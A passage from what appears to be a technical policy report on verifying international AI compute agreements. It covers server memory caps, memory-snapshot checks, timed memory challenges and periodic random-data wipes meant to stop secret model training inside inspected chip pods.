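| Host memory | 4–8 TB | Staff can add or replace modules after an inspection |
| Expansion memory | None to many terabytes | It can be on add-in cards or in a separate box |
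| Storage | 20 TB or more | Operators need some for models, logs and idle caches |

Inspectors would also have to look for other servers inside the boundary, because a machine without accelerators could hold terabytes of optimizer states if it had a fast link to the chips. A memory module's label does not prove its size. Cankaya assumes that each side will distrust any semiconductor device it did not make, even after inspecting it.

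The cap would need an allowance for ordinary host memory and storage. Allowing even 1 TB of host memory per server would bring the 16-chip pod's total memory to 3.5 TB and increase the largest model it could train from 125 to 290 billion parameters. By comparison, the bandwidth limit needs monitoring at the pod's boundary, and the compute limit needs only a count of the chips.

### Checking what is in memory

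Inspectors could also verify compliance without a memory cap by checking what the chips are storing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that operators declare whether each workload is training or inference, and which memory locations will hold the weights, training data and usage data. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared workload.

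Training and serving should look different in such snapshots, because only training changes the weights at every step and stores Adam's running averages.

The snapshots would require new hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests building processors into future HBM stacks, where they would have direct access to the data. It also notes that network cards can already read a chip's HBM.

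Cankaya describes a check that needs no trusted processor inside the chip. The inspector asks a machine for randomly chosen pieces of the data it is supposed to hold, and times the answers. Reading local DRAM takes about 0.1 microseconds, fetching data from another server's memory takes 1 to 2 microseconds, and reading from a very fast flash drive takes several. A late answer suggests the data is somewhere else. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of telling two servers' memories apart over a network, and the timing device might have to be very close to the memory.

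The same method can show that a machine has no free memory. The inspector fills all the memory with incompressible random data, then asks for samples of it. If the machine secretly kept something else, some of the random data would be missing. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for all the HBM and host memory in a pod, and hours for its flash drives. The inspector must already know the machine's capacity, so the check can't reveal an undeclared memory module, and someone still has to open the server to look for one.

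Filling the memory also erases whatever was there, so anyone secretly training a model would have to send the training state out of the pod before each wipe to save it. Slow links would make this difficult, since sending DeepSeek-V3's 8.1 TB training state at 1 MB/s would take about 93 days. If inspectors wiped a 16-chip pod every week, a secret run could complete only about 0.1% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining before losing its work.

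The operator would lose some serving time to weekly wipes, and reloading the model would require an exception to the bandwidth limit, since 671 GB takes eight days at 1 MB/s. BIS's example allows for this by limiting traffic in only one direction, so weights could enter quickly while data left slowly. The wipes would be much less effective against adapters, because a 13 GB adapter could leave the pod in under four hours and return after the wipe.
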